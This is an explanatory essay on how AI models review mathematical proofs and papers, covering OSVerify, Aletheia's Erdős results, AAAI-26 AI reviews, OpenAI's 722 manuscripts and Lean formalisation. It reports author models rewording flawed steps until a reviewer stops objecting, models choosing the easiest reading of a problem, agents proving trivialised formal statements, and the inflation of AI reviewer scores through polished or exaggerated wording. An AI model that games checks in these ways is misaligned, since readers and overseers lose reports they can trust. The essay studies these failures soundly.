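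A fair comparison would need at least two more runs on the uncorrected draft: repeated ordinary reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol using as much total computation as OSVerify did, and OSVerify with Astra. Liu ran OSVerify with Astra at maximum effort only after the first OSVerify run had found the error, and the Astra run reported no further issues. The matched-budget tests, which covered both research-level and competition problems, are better evidence that the procedure helps, although they used a much weaker model.

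The cases we know about are probably also somewhat unrepresentative. A developer has more reason to write about a draft where the new tool found something than about one where it found nothing or where an ordinary review found the error first.

### Tang's manuscript

Liu describes another case with more serious errors. Q. Tang used AI to write a proof of a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer presented at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians. The conjecture states that two differently constructed bases are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof again.

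These misses are more worrying than the one in the Manin constant draft, because an author who relied on the ordinary reviews would have twice posted a broken proof. They are also less surprising, because ChatGPT and Codex are both OpenAI products, so the reviews probably came from the same model family as the proof. A review by Claude or Gemini might have caught one of the errors at a fraction of the cost. Liu's account doesn't include such a review, so this case can't separate the benefit of OSVerify from the benefit of using a different model family either.

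The two cases suggest different lessons about when to stop reviewing. After twelve clean reports on the Manin constant draft, the authors were right to believe the main result, though the draft still contained a mistake. Tang's manuscript received three clean reports on its repaired proof, but the proof did not work. Before OSVerify ran, the two situations would have looked much the same to an author.

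### Who else might see the draft?

To get a review, an author usually has to send unpublished work to a company that also builds systems to prove theorems. The STOC organisers promised not to log or store the papers, train the model on them, or use them for anything except the one review. Only the automated pipeline would have access to the papers, unless it broke down and one of four named organisers had to look at a paper to fix it. Authors could declare a conflict of interest with any of the four.

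The organisers also promised not to pass the reviews to the programme committee, which decides what the conference accepts. Woodruff, in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, told authors that the reviews were for their eyes only, although the full terms let the organisers see them too. Two of the organisers, Woodruff and Jayaram, sat on the committee, so authors had to trust them to keep the two roles separate. STOC also asked authors to talk to the organisers before sharing a review publicly. This request is understandable for an experiment, but it may partly explain why few independent accounts of the tool's mistakes have appeared.

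Different terms apply when an author pastes a draft into an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and users of personal accounts can opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). An author with a personal account needs to check this setting before uploading a draft.

The controversy that title refers to made many mathematicians more nervous about sharing drafts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material in Codex had played a role.

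In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public, or had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

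Andreas Thom, a mathematician who works on non-sofic groups, has raised a similar concern about an earlier OpenAI result in that field. He and his colleagues had discussed the subject with ChatGPT before the announcement. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which cites The Verge, Thom wants OpenAI to show that it did not use those conversations, and argues that de-identifying a conversation removes the name but leaves the mathematical idea. This is a serious objection for a mathematician, because the valuable part of a draft is its argument, which removing personal details does not protect.

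When Gehrunger recommended running an AI check before posting a manuscript, the first reader to comment replied, "You can get buckmastered." The fear is that an uploaded draft could help a company reach a result before the author does. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

A competitor may not need to see the draft. By OpenAI's account, its effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two famous problems. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make someone spend millions of dollars to get there first. If so, telling colleagues about a breakthrough may be riskier than uploading the proof to an account with training turned off.

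Neither risk is large for most papers, because no company is trying to prove the same lemma. An author with a result that others would race to prove can wait until the paper is nearly ready, run the review, check the flags and post the paper within days, which leaves little time for a leak. Running an open model on one's own computer avoids the upload, but the best open model in the K2 Team's test found about a third fewer of the known errors than Astra did, and models of that size need far more hardware than most mathematicians have.

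## Can a second model judge how well a paper is written?

A second model is good at finding writing faults that an author can confirm by looking, such as an undefined symbol. Its opinion of a paper's quality deserves much less weight because it depends heavily on wording. Some of the advice clearly helps, since more than 85% of authors who answered the STOC and ICML surveys reported clearer papers, but the author still has to decide which suggestions to accept.

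### What a model can check and what it has to judge

Some questions about writing can be answered by checking the paper and its references, such as whether the paper defines every symbol, whether λ stands for two different things, whether the main theorem has the same hypotheses in the introduction as in Section 5, and whether a cited paper contains the result. Other questions depend on the reader, such as whether the introduction motivates the problem, whether a lemma comes too early, how much detail a proof needs, and how important the theorem is.

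Models suit the first kind better. Searching 40 pages for a second use of λ takes more patience than taste, and the author can confirm the answer in seconds. *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025) states the general principle that models help most where their output is easy to verify. Pixton reports only secondhand that they are useful for feedback on clarity. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for conference reviewing and would let AI look for formatting errors and invented references.

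Questions of judgement can't be checked this way. A specialist and a graduate student can reasonably disagree about whether a proof needs another line. An author will notice if a model is wrong about λ, but may follow bad advice about motivation and never find out.

### Checking citations and claims

Citations are a good example of a part of writing that can be checked. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 AI agents that writes a paper from experimental results. One agent, the citation auditor, compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited paper and marks the citation as supported, unsupported or unverifiable.

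To test the auditor, the researchers changed five citations in a finished paper to point to papers that didn't support the text. The auditor flagged all five in each of three runs and raised no false alarms on six untouched citations. It also gave specific reasons. For instance, it pointed out that a sentence about robust loss functions cited a paper that instead proposed a way to correct a loss function.

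This was a small test, and citations in mathematics are often harder to check. An abstract usually describes a paper's method, but not details such as whether Lemma 4.7 requires a compact space. An author who cites that lemma should attach the cited paper and ask the model to quote the lemma's hypotheses.

Some checks don't need a model. During a revision, one term in a ScientistCrew paper changed from "noise rate" to "flip rate" in four sections at once. A simple program caught this by searching for rejected variants of each term, and an author could do the same with a text editor.

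Overclaims are harder to catch, because the model has to compare a sentence with everything the paper establishes. A second auditor model found all six planted overclaims in every run, with two false alarms in 57 checks of untouched sentences. But when two people audited five finished papers by hand, overclaiming was the main error they found. One paper made a claim about "linear classifiers" after testing only logistic regression. The auditor model had accepted this because it matched the sentence to a narrower claim that the data supported.

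The researchers then had the auditor read the claims only after listing what each study had not tested. It caught four of the five overclaims, up from three, though the researchers designed this step after seeing the errors. A mathematician could similarly ask a model to list the cases a theorem excludes, such as noncompact spaces, and then to find any sentence in the introduction that seems to include them.

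### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviewing, at the major AI conference AAAI-26, where all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received an AI review. GPT-5 assessed each paper in five stages: story (whether the evidence supports the main argument), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

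The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and appeared alongside at least two human reviews.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table gives the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

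| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

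The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents seem to have valued the individual suggestions more than the judgments of importance.

These comparisons weren't blind, since everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so comparing the averages partly means comparing different raters.

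Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in 120 published papers and compared the full system with a single request for a review.

| Kind of flaw | Found with one request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

When asked for a review in a single request, the model was best at finding errors of correctness and worst at finding flaws in how the paper explained its significance. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of those flaws, but the system dropped some when it merged its findings into one review. An author who wants comments on the writing should therefore probably ask for them separately. The test was limited because a model generated the flaws and nobody counted false alarms.

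Some of this should carry over to mathematics. Respondents complained about misread equations, a familiar source of false alarms, even though the organisers had also given GPT-5 a text version with the equations in LaTeX. They also complained that the reviews showed a shallow understanding of particular fields, a problem that could be worse in a subject that few people work on.

The ratings for presentation are harder to apply to mathematical papers, because presenting an experiment is different from presenting a proof. The closest evidence from mathematics is the STOC survey, which can't show which advice made the papers clearer.

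### How machine proofs differ from human ones

There is better evidence on how models write proofs themselves. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They compared the models' proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

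The citation similarity of two proofs is the number of sources that both cite divided by the number that either cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Proofs from repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another, but only 0.37 with the human proofs.

| Source of proofs | Average length in words | Citations to definitions and basic assumptions |
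|---|---|---|
| Heath's Euclid | 314 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | about 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 48% |

The models tended to rebuild an argument from its foundations where Euclid cited an earlier theorem. For example, Proposition 5.18 states that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. Euclid proves this by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof checks the definition of proportion directly.

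Part of the difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves many definitions implicit. In about 68% of cases, Opus followed the same path as Euclid and differed only in how finely it cited its sources. But even when the researchers counted only citations to other propositions, the models still reached further back than Euclid, so the listing requirement doesn't explain the whole difference. Another human author might also have differed from Euclid.

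Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference, so an author who wants a model to shorten a proof may need to name the theorem it should cite. The experiment didn't measure how easy the proofs were to read or how models review other people's proofs. A model that writes this way might also ask an author for details that a specialist would skip, but this is only a guess.

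### Praise, polish and confident wording

A model's overall opinion of a paper is often too generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of conference papers. The prompt didn't ask the models for a recommendation, but these phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama (94%), 21 of 50 by Qwen (42%) and 16 of 50 by GPT (32%), compared with 44 of 192 human reviews (23%).

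Models also score papers higher than human reviewers do. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, so a second model's agreement that a paper is good adds little evidence that it is.

Models may also rate machine-written prose more highly, including text from other models. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek models to write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ones. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a newer DeepSeek model all gave the machine-written papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10, even though those papers contained predicted results instead of real experiments.

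The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs where the models had most strongly favoured the machine-written paper. People preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33%. Picking the most extreme pairs makes such a reversal more likely, so these results don't show how often people would disagree with the models in general.

By contrast, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews were more lenient towards all papers, especially weak ones, and did not particularly favor papers written with AI help. Those papers seemed to benefit only because more of them were weak. But general leniency can't easily explain another result from *LLM-REVal*. When a model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the reported results, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Either the reviewing models favored the style or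 the polishing made the papers clearer.

Wording can even change how a model rates the soundness of the research. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite only the abstracts of 80 rejected papers. One method exaggerated the paper's claims, another kept the meaning the same, and a third wrote a new abstract from a summary. Each method generated about 20 or more versions and kept the one that an AI reviewer scored highest.

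For about 38% of the papers, at least one of the three methods raised the rating by a statistically significant amount. With three methods tried on each paper, luck alone would produce such a rise for at most about 15% of papers, so the effect is probably real. In the successful cases, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, even though only the abstract had changed. Exaggeration raised scores, but writing a new abstract raised them more, so confident claims are only part of the explanation. The experiment used fairly small models and didn't test proof checking. As a precaution, an author can leave out the abstract when asking a model to check a proof, and provide only the proof, its definitions and the results it uses.

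One attempt can be enough to raise a score. Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite 60 papers in a single pass, guided by an AI review of each paper. This cost about $0.25 per paper and raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

The rewrites added emphatic words such as "strong" and "robust", but also cautious ones such as "may" and "typically". In mathematics, a cautious word can change the claim. For example, "the sequence typically converges" is a weaker claim than "the sequence converges". Some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

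The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 means identical. That is a modest change from one rewrite, but many authors taking the same advice could push papers towards one style.

This pressure might also affect which results authors emphasise. *LLM-REVal* found that language models scored papers about the failures or risks of AI systems 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers about new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. A model might also undervalue a paper whose main result is a counterexample, though nobody seems to have tested this.

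### Which advice to take

Consider a short proof that any *n* + 1 different integers from 1 to 2*n* include two where one divides the other:

> Write each chosen number as 2ᵏ*n*, where *n* is odd. There are only *n* possible odd parts, so two of the numbers share one. The smaller divides the larger.

The argument is correct but dense, and it uses *n* for two different things. The table gives made-up examples of advice a model might offer, based on the habits described above.

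| Advice | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use another letter for the odd part | Take | The second sentence is ambiguous without this change |
| Explain why there are only *n* odd parts | Take | A short phrase is enough |
| Name the pigeonhole principle | Depends on the reader | It may help a student, but a specialist will recognise it |
| Prove that every positive integer is a power of 2 times an odd number | Refuse | Readers of this proof will know it |
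| Split the proof into three labelled steps | Refuse | The proof is only three sentences long |
| Call it "a powerful and elegant argument" | Refuse | This adds no mathematics and may make a reviewer model more lenient |

After taking the first two suggestions, the author has:

> Write each chosen number as 2ᵏ*m*, where *m* is odd. The only possible values of *m* are the *n* odd numbers below 2*n*, so two of the chosen numbers have the same *m*. The smaller of these two divides the larger.

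An author can test whether a passage is clear by asking the model to explain the main idea in its own words instead of asking for a grade. A wrong explanation may point to an unclear sentence, but a correct one is weaker evidence of clarity, especially for a well-known proof, because the model may already know the argument.

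## What happens when a draft is revised until the AI reviewer approves it?

An author who gets a list of errors will usually fix them and ask for another review. Repeating this until the reviewer model has no serious objections can turn a broken proof into a correct one. But any errors left in the draft at that point are ones that this reviewer can't detect.

Programs that prove theorems run this loop automatically. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. One part writes a solution, a second looks for flaws and a third repairs them, until the second part approves the solution or the program reaches a preset limit. Rethlas, an open-source program that Liu helped to build, works similarly. Once its verifier accepts a proof, Rethlas adds "verified" to the file's name, although no person has checked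 the proof at that point.

People also run looser versions of this process by hand. For the First Proof problems, OpenAI arranged a back-and-forth between its own model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. According to Liu, experts later judged the solutions to about five of the ten problems correct.

### What the loop gains

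On problems within its reach, the solutions Aletheia approved were usually right. It returned solutions to 29 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems and scored 98.3% on those 29. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of those solutions were right. Because Aletheia can give up, it is much more useful than a program that always returns a proof.

The extra computation doesn't seem to explain all of this. On both sets, Aletheia did better than Gemini Deep Think when the two used the same underlying model and similar amounts of computation. Feng and colleagues also gave 13 problems that Aletheia had solved to Deep Think, which solved 8 of them with about twice the computation. That second comparison favours Aletheia, though, because the problems were chosen from its successes.

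A stricter reviewer can make the loop more productive. Nie and colleagues combined a proving program with OSVerify, which checks each proposed error separately. Together they proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a research area that connects number theory with ideas from physics, and experts confirmed the proofs. We can't estimate from these successes how often a proof that OSVerify approves is wrong.

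### Why approval can mean so little

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate proofs are valid, and the reviewer catches 80% of the flawed ones and rejects 10% of the valid ones. It approves 9 valid proofs and 18 flawed ones. Only a third of the approved proofs are valid, even though the reviewer judges 81 of the 100 correctly.

By the earlier formula for reading effort, a person would have to read three approved proofs on average to find a valid one. To raise the valid share from a third to 95% with the same candidates, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of the flawed proofs. Better candidates help far more. If 90 of the 100 candidates were valid, the original reviewer would approve 81 valid proofs and 2 flawed ones, so almost 98% of the approved proofs would be valid.

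### How repair can make it worse

In the first example, the reviewer rejects 73 of the 100 proofs, and only 1 of those 73 is valid. The proofs that go on to be repaired therefore include a much smaller share of valid ones than the original 100 did.

Suppose that each repair has a 5% chance of making a flawed proof valid. If the repair fails, the proof is still flawed, and the reviewer again has an 80% chance of catching it. Suppose also that a valid proof stays valid when revised, and that the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same version. The table shows what happens if all the rejected proofs are revised and reviewed again.

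| Reviews | Proofs approved so far | Valid among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 9 (33%) |
| 2 | 45 | 13 (29%) |
| 3 | 58 | 16 (28%) |
| 5 | 76 | 20 (26%) |
| Until all pass | 100 | 25 (25%) |

The loop raised the number of valid proofs from 9 to 25 but made each approval less trustworthy. It is therefore more useful to someone who wants as many correct proofs as possible and has experts to sort through the results than to an author with one approved draft.

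The result depends on how often repairs succeed. If 20% of them succeeded, the valid share would rise to 50% instead of falling. The break-even success rate in this example is about 9%. Repairs probably succeed much more often than that when the error is a missing hypothesis, but not when the whole approach to a conjecture is wrong.

The example also overstates how well the loop works, because it assumes that new errors are as easy to catch as the old ones. An author model might answer this particular reviewer's objections by fixing the flawed step or by rewording it until the reviewer stops objecting, and the reviewer can't always tell the difference. If the reviewer's chance of catching a flawed proof drops from 80% to 60% after the first repair, the final share of valid proofs falls from 25% to about 18%.

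Something like this happened to Aletheia's citations. Without web search, the underlying model often invented papers. After training it to use search, Feng and colleagues saw far fewer invented papers, but subtler errors took their place. In one answer, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain. This citation would pass a check that the paper exists. The change came from training rather than a revision loop, but I expect a loop to have much the same effect, because it removes the errors that the check can detect.

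### A reviewer kept out of the loop

A reviewer that took no part in the revisions gives better evidence, because nobody revised the draft to satisfy it. For example, 25 of the 100 approved proofs at the bottom of the table are valid. If a new reviewer has the same original rates and its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, it passes about 22 of the valid proofs and 15 of the flawed ones, which raises the valid share to 60%.

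That is optimistic, because real reviewers share blind spots, as those in Grayzel's test did. If the new reviewer in the example catches only half of the surviving flawed proofs, the valid share still rises from 25% to 37.5%.

A new reviewer provides this check only once. If the author keeps revising the draft until the new reviewer stops objecting, that reviewer's approval has the same weakness as the first one's. It makes sense to save one model, preferably a strong one from another family, until the author thinks the paper is finished.

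A fresh session is a partial substitute. Rethlas starts its verifier afresh for each submission and shows it only the proof and the references, so earlier rounds can't make it more lenient, as they seem to have done to the continuing critic in *ProofCouncil*. But the verifier has the same gaps in its knowledge every time, and a long loop gives the author model many chances to make an error that the verifier can't detect because of them. If a flawed proof is never fixed and has a 20% chance of passing each review, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one review in ten.

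### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The best evidence on how far to trust a loop's approval comes from a test on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran the program Aletheia on the 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects Erdős's problems. Aletheia's own verifier approved answers to 212 of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how mathematicians graded the 200 answers that they could definitely mark right or wrong.

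| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So 63 answers (31.5%) were technically correct. The similarity to the one third in the worked example is a coincidence. The mathematicians graded only the answers the verifier approved, so we don't know how many valid proofs it discarded or what share of the flawed ones it caught.

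The 50 answers to the wrong question are more interesting than the 137 flawed ones because checking the proofs alone would not have exposed them. Aletheia hadn't received the site's conventions, so it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. Sometimes the listed problem was faulty. The site had copied problem 75 accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated it there.

Feng and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that this wasn't the intended meaning. Revising a draft until the reviewer approves it could easily strengthen this tendency, because the reviewer is more likely to approve a proof of the easier version.

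The 13 good answers still needed a lot of work. Nine of the problems already had solutions in the literature, which left four answers that seemed new. Feng and colleagues had at one point counted nine new answers. Searching the literature and working out the intended meaning of each problem took them longer than checking the proofs.

The experts didn't always agree about correctness either. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, which relied in one step on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four accepted this step, but the fifth thought it wasn't rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Different graders might therefore have reversed a few of the verdicts in the table.

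The model that produced these answers was weaker than one Google had a month later and far weaker than today's, so I wouldn't use 31.5% as an estimate for a current system. Misread questions seem more likely to persist, since a stronger prover can still prove the wrong statement.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

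The amount of checking before release varied. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Liu describes about half of the manuscripts as unverified at release. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have problems and promised to correct them quickly. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions a protocol for revising the papers. Only ten of the results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't see how many drafts the model wrote for the rest.

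OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of one sign error. The error broke an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

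The sign error did so much damage because the papers build on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, one of the most important in the release, depends on two other new results from the same release. Such errors add up quickly when a program treats each approved result as settled. In one run of Danus, a proving program that Liu also worked on, the final theorem depended on 499 facts that the verifier had approved. If 1% of approved facts were wrong, the chance that all 499 were right would be less than 1%. Another mathematician had independently proved the main results from that run, so the theorem wasn't in doubt.

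Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems, including the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. After revision, the main conclusions of all eleven papers still held.

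These results are mixed evidence about the quality of OpenAI's internal review. The review missed real errors in all eleven papers checked. The developers of OSVerify chose those papers, so we can't extend that rate to all 722 manuscripts, but it's hard to believe that they happened to pick the only bad ones. However, all eleven main results survived, and OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider a few repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

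I think the defender is right about the eleven papers but less convincing about the rest. All eleven, which OSVerify examined, needed corrections. We can't infer much about the final number from the seventeen changes made in the first few days (2.4% of the manuscripts), because very few people can have read the other 705 by then. Internal approval was a decent guide to whether the main theorem was true, but authors could not rely on it to judge whether a paper was ready to post.

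It may also matter that OSVerify used GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, for this review. It found mistakes that the internal review had missed, so a reviewer that takes no part in the revision loop and follows a more thorough procedure can help even if it comes from the same model family. We can't separate the effects of those two advantages here.

Posting first and correcting later also moves work from the author to the readers. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that releasing unverified machine-made solutions can shift a substantial burden onto other researchers.

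### Repairs that do harm

So far the reviewer's mistakes have mostly been errors it missed. When a draft is revised until the reviewer approves it, the reviewer's false objections can also lead to changes, and an author who wants a clean report has a reason to give in to them.

Suppose a paper proves that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every integer *n* ≥ 1. The expression equals (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), a product of three consecutive integers, so both 2 and 3 divide it. The reviewer objects that the theorem fails for *n* = 1, because the product is then 0. This is wrong, since 0 = 6 × 0, but an author in a hurry might change the condition to *n* ≥ 2, and the reviewer would approve the new version. If a later section uses the theorem for *n* = 1, the change has introduced a gap in the paper.

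A current model is unlikely to make such an elementary mistake, but similar ones happen in harder material. One example is the false objection, described earlier, that a condition in OpenAI's lemma about quantum games was the wrong way round. Reversing the condition would probably have made a true lemma false.

As a rough calculation, suppose careful authors write 100 drafts, 6 of them with a serious error, and the reviewer rejects 80% of flawed drafts and 20% of correct ones. It then rejects about 5 flawed drafts and 19 correct ones. If the authors accept every rejection without checking it and half of the needed repairs succeed, they fix 2 or 3 papers and alter 19 correct ones. If more than about 13% of those needless repairs introduce a serious error, more papers will be flawed than at the start.

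DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, addresses false objections. As Nie and colleagues note, it trains a verifier to identify issues in proofs. It also adds a second check on whether those issues are real. Without the second check, a verifier could reject a flawed proof for an invented reason, and the next revision would change a step that was already correct.

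The rules of a revision loop can also introduce errors. Rethlas requires the author model to quote in full every outside result it uses, which should make citations easier to check. In a proof about algebraic groups, the model needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and quoting it would have meant reproducing protected text. Liu explains that the model instead cited a survey article, whose version of the theorem omits the part the proof needed. The argument was otherwise correct, and the book's theorem would have sufficed.

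Weakening a theorem is the easiest way to win approval, and it can happen gradually. An author might add a smoothness assumption in one round and restrict the result to finite sets in the next, and each change looks reasonable to a reviewer that sees only the latest version. A weaker theorem is fine if the author discloses that it is weaker. OpenAI, for example, reports that about 27% of its 372 results settle only special cases of the original problem.

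An author can guard against this by writing down the main theorem before the first review and treating any change to it as a separate decision. The author should add a hypothesis only after finding a counterexample to the statement without it, or after trying and failing to prove the step without it.

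## What can a proof assistant or a human referee settle that a second model cannot?

A proof assistant can settle whether a proof establishes a precisely stated theorem, which a second model can't do however many times it reports no errors. But a proof assistant can't check whether that theorem is the one in the paper. A person has to compare the two and judge whether the result is new, important and understandable. Models can help with these judgments, but they can only offer opinions.

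### How Lean checks a proof

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, an author or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Many standard definitions already exist in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. This short example proves that *a*² + *b*² is at least 2*ab* for all real numbers:

```
theorem sum_of_squares (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
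```

The first line is the statement. The second gives Lean the fact that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative and calls `nlinarith`, a program that searches for the remaining algebra. The search must produce a complete proof built from basic logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A bug in the search can therefore waste time, but only a bug in the kernel or a false axiom would let a false theorem through.

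An author can mark an unfinished step with `sorry`, and Lean reports that the proof is incomplete. A reader can also use one command to list the axioms a theorem depends on.

A reviewer model may fill a gap in a proof without mentioning it, as GPT-OSS-120B did. A proof assistant's kernel rejects a proof with a gap, and it gives the same answer every time. It can also check proofs that nobody could referee. Fukui recounts how referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, said they were only "99% certain" after years of work. Hales and his collaborators finished a machine-checked version in 2014. In November 2026, Lean's developers and the Mathlib team certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release.

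A failed check in a proof assistant is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the theorem may be false, the proof may have a gap, the translator may have chosen a bad definition, or Mathlib may lack something the proof needs. By contrast, a specific objection from a reviewer model can be easy to confirm, but a clean report is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

### Proving the wrong statement

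The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is not bounded. But an author trying to prove that it is bounded could get Lean to accept any of the following statements, because they are all true.

| Change to the claim | Formal statement | Why it is easy to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered quantifiers | For every term there is a number *C* at least as large as that term | Take *C* to be the term itself |
| Extra hypothesis | If every term is below 100, the sequence is bounded | The hypothesis already contains the conclusion |
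| Wrong definition | The sequence is "bounded", meaning that every term is finite | Every whole number is finite |

In real papers, this change in meaning is common and harder to spot. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their system translate 143 problems from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only about 57% to 62% kept the original meaning. The system used two open models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the strongest models may do better.

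Software can't entirely remove the need for a reader to decide whether a formal statement means what the author meant. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why. A program can only compare two formal statements, so checking a formal statement against the author's informal one first requires a formal version of the informal one. That version then needs the same check, and so on.

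A reader who trusts the proof assistant's kernel has much less to read, because they can skip the formal proof and compare only the theorem statement and the definitions it depends on with the paper.

### Reviewing a formal proof behind MIP\* = RE

MIP\* = RE is a theorem about a verifier who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement. It implies that the provers can convince the verifier that a given program halts, although no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. The first proof relied on an earlier result that had a gap, and the corrected proof uses a weaker result that is enough.

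*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the replacement into Lean. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines in 63 days, while people set the goals and resolved disagreements with the published proof.

Automated and human reviewers left 21,651 comments and reports on the project. About 55% concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper, even though Lean was already checking every proof. Three of the problems they found resemble the tricks in the table above.

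| What the paper required | What the agents wrote | Time until someone flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Projections close to a given measurement, on the same space | The number 1, as a projection on an unrelated one-dimensional space | Under a day |
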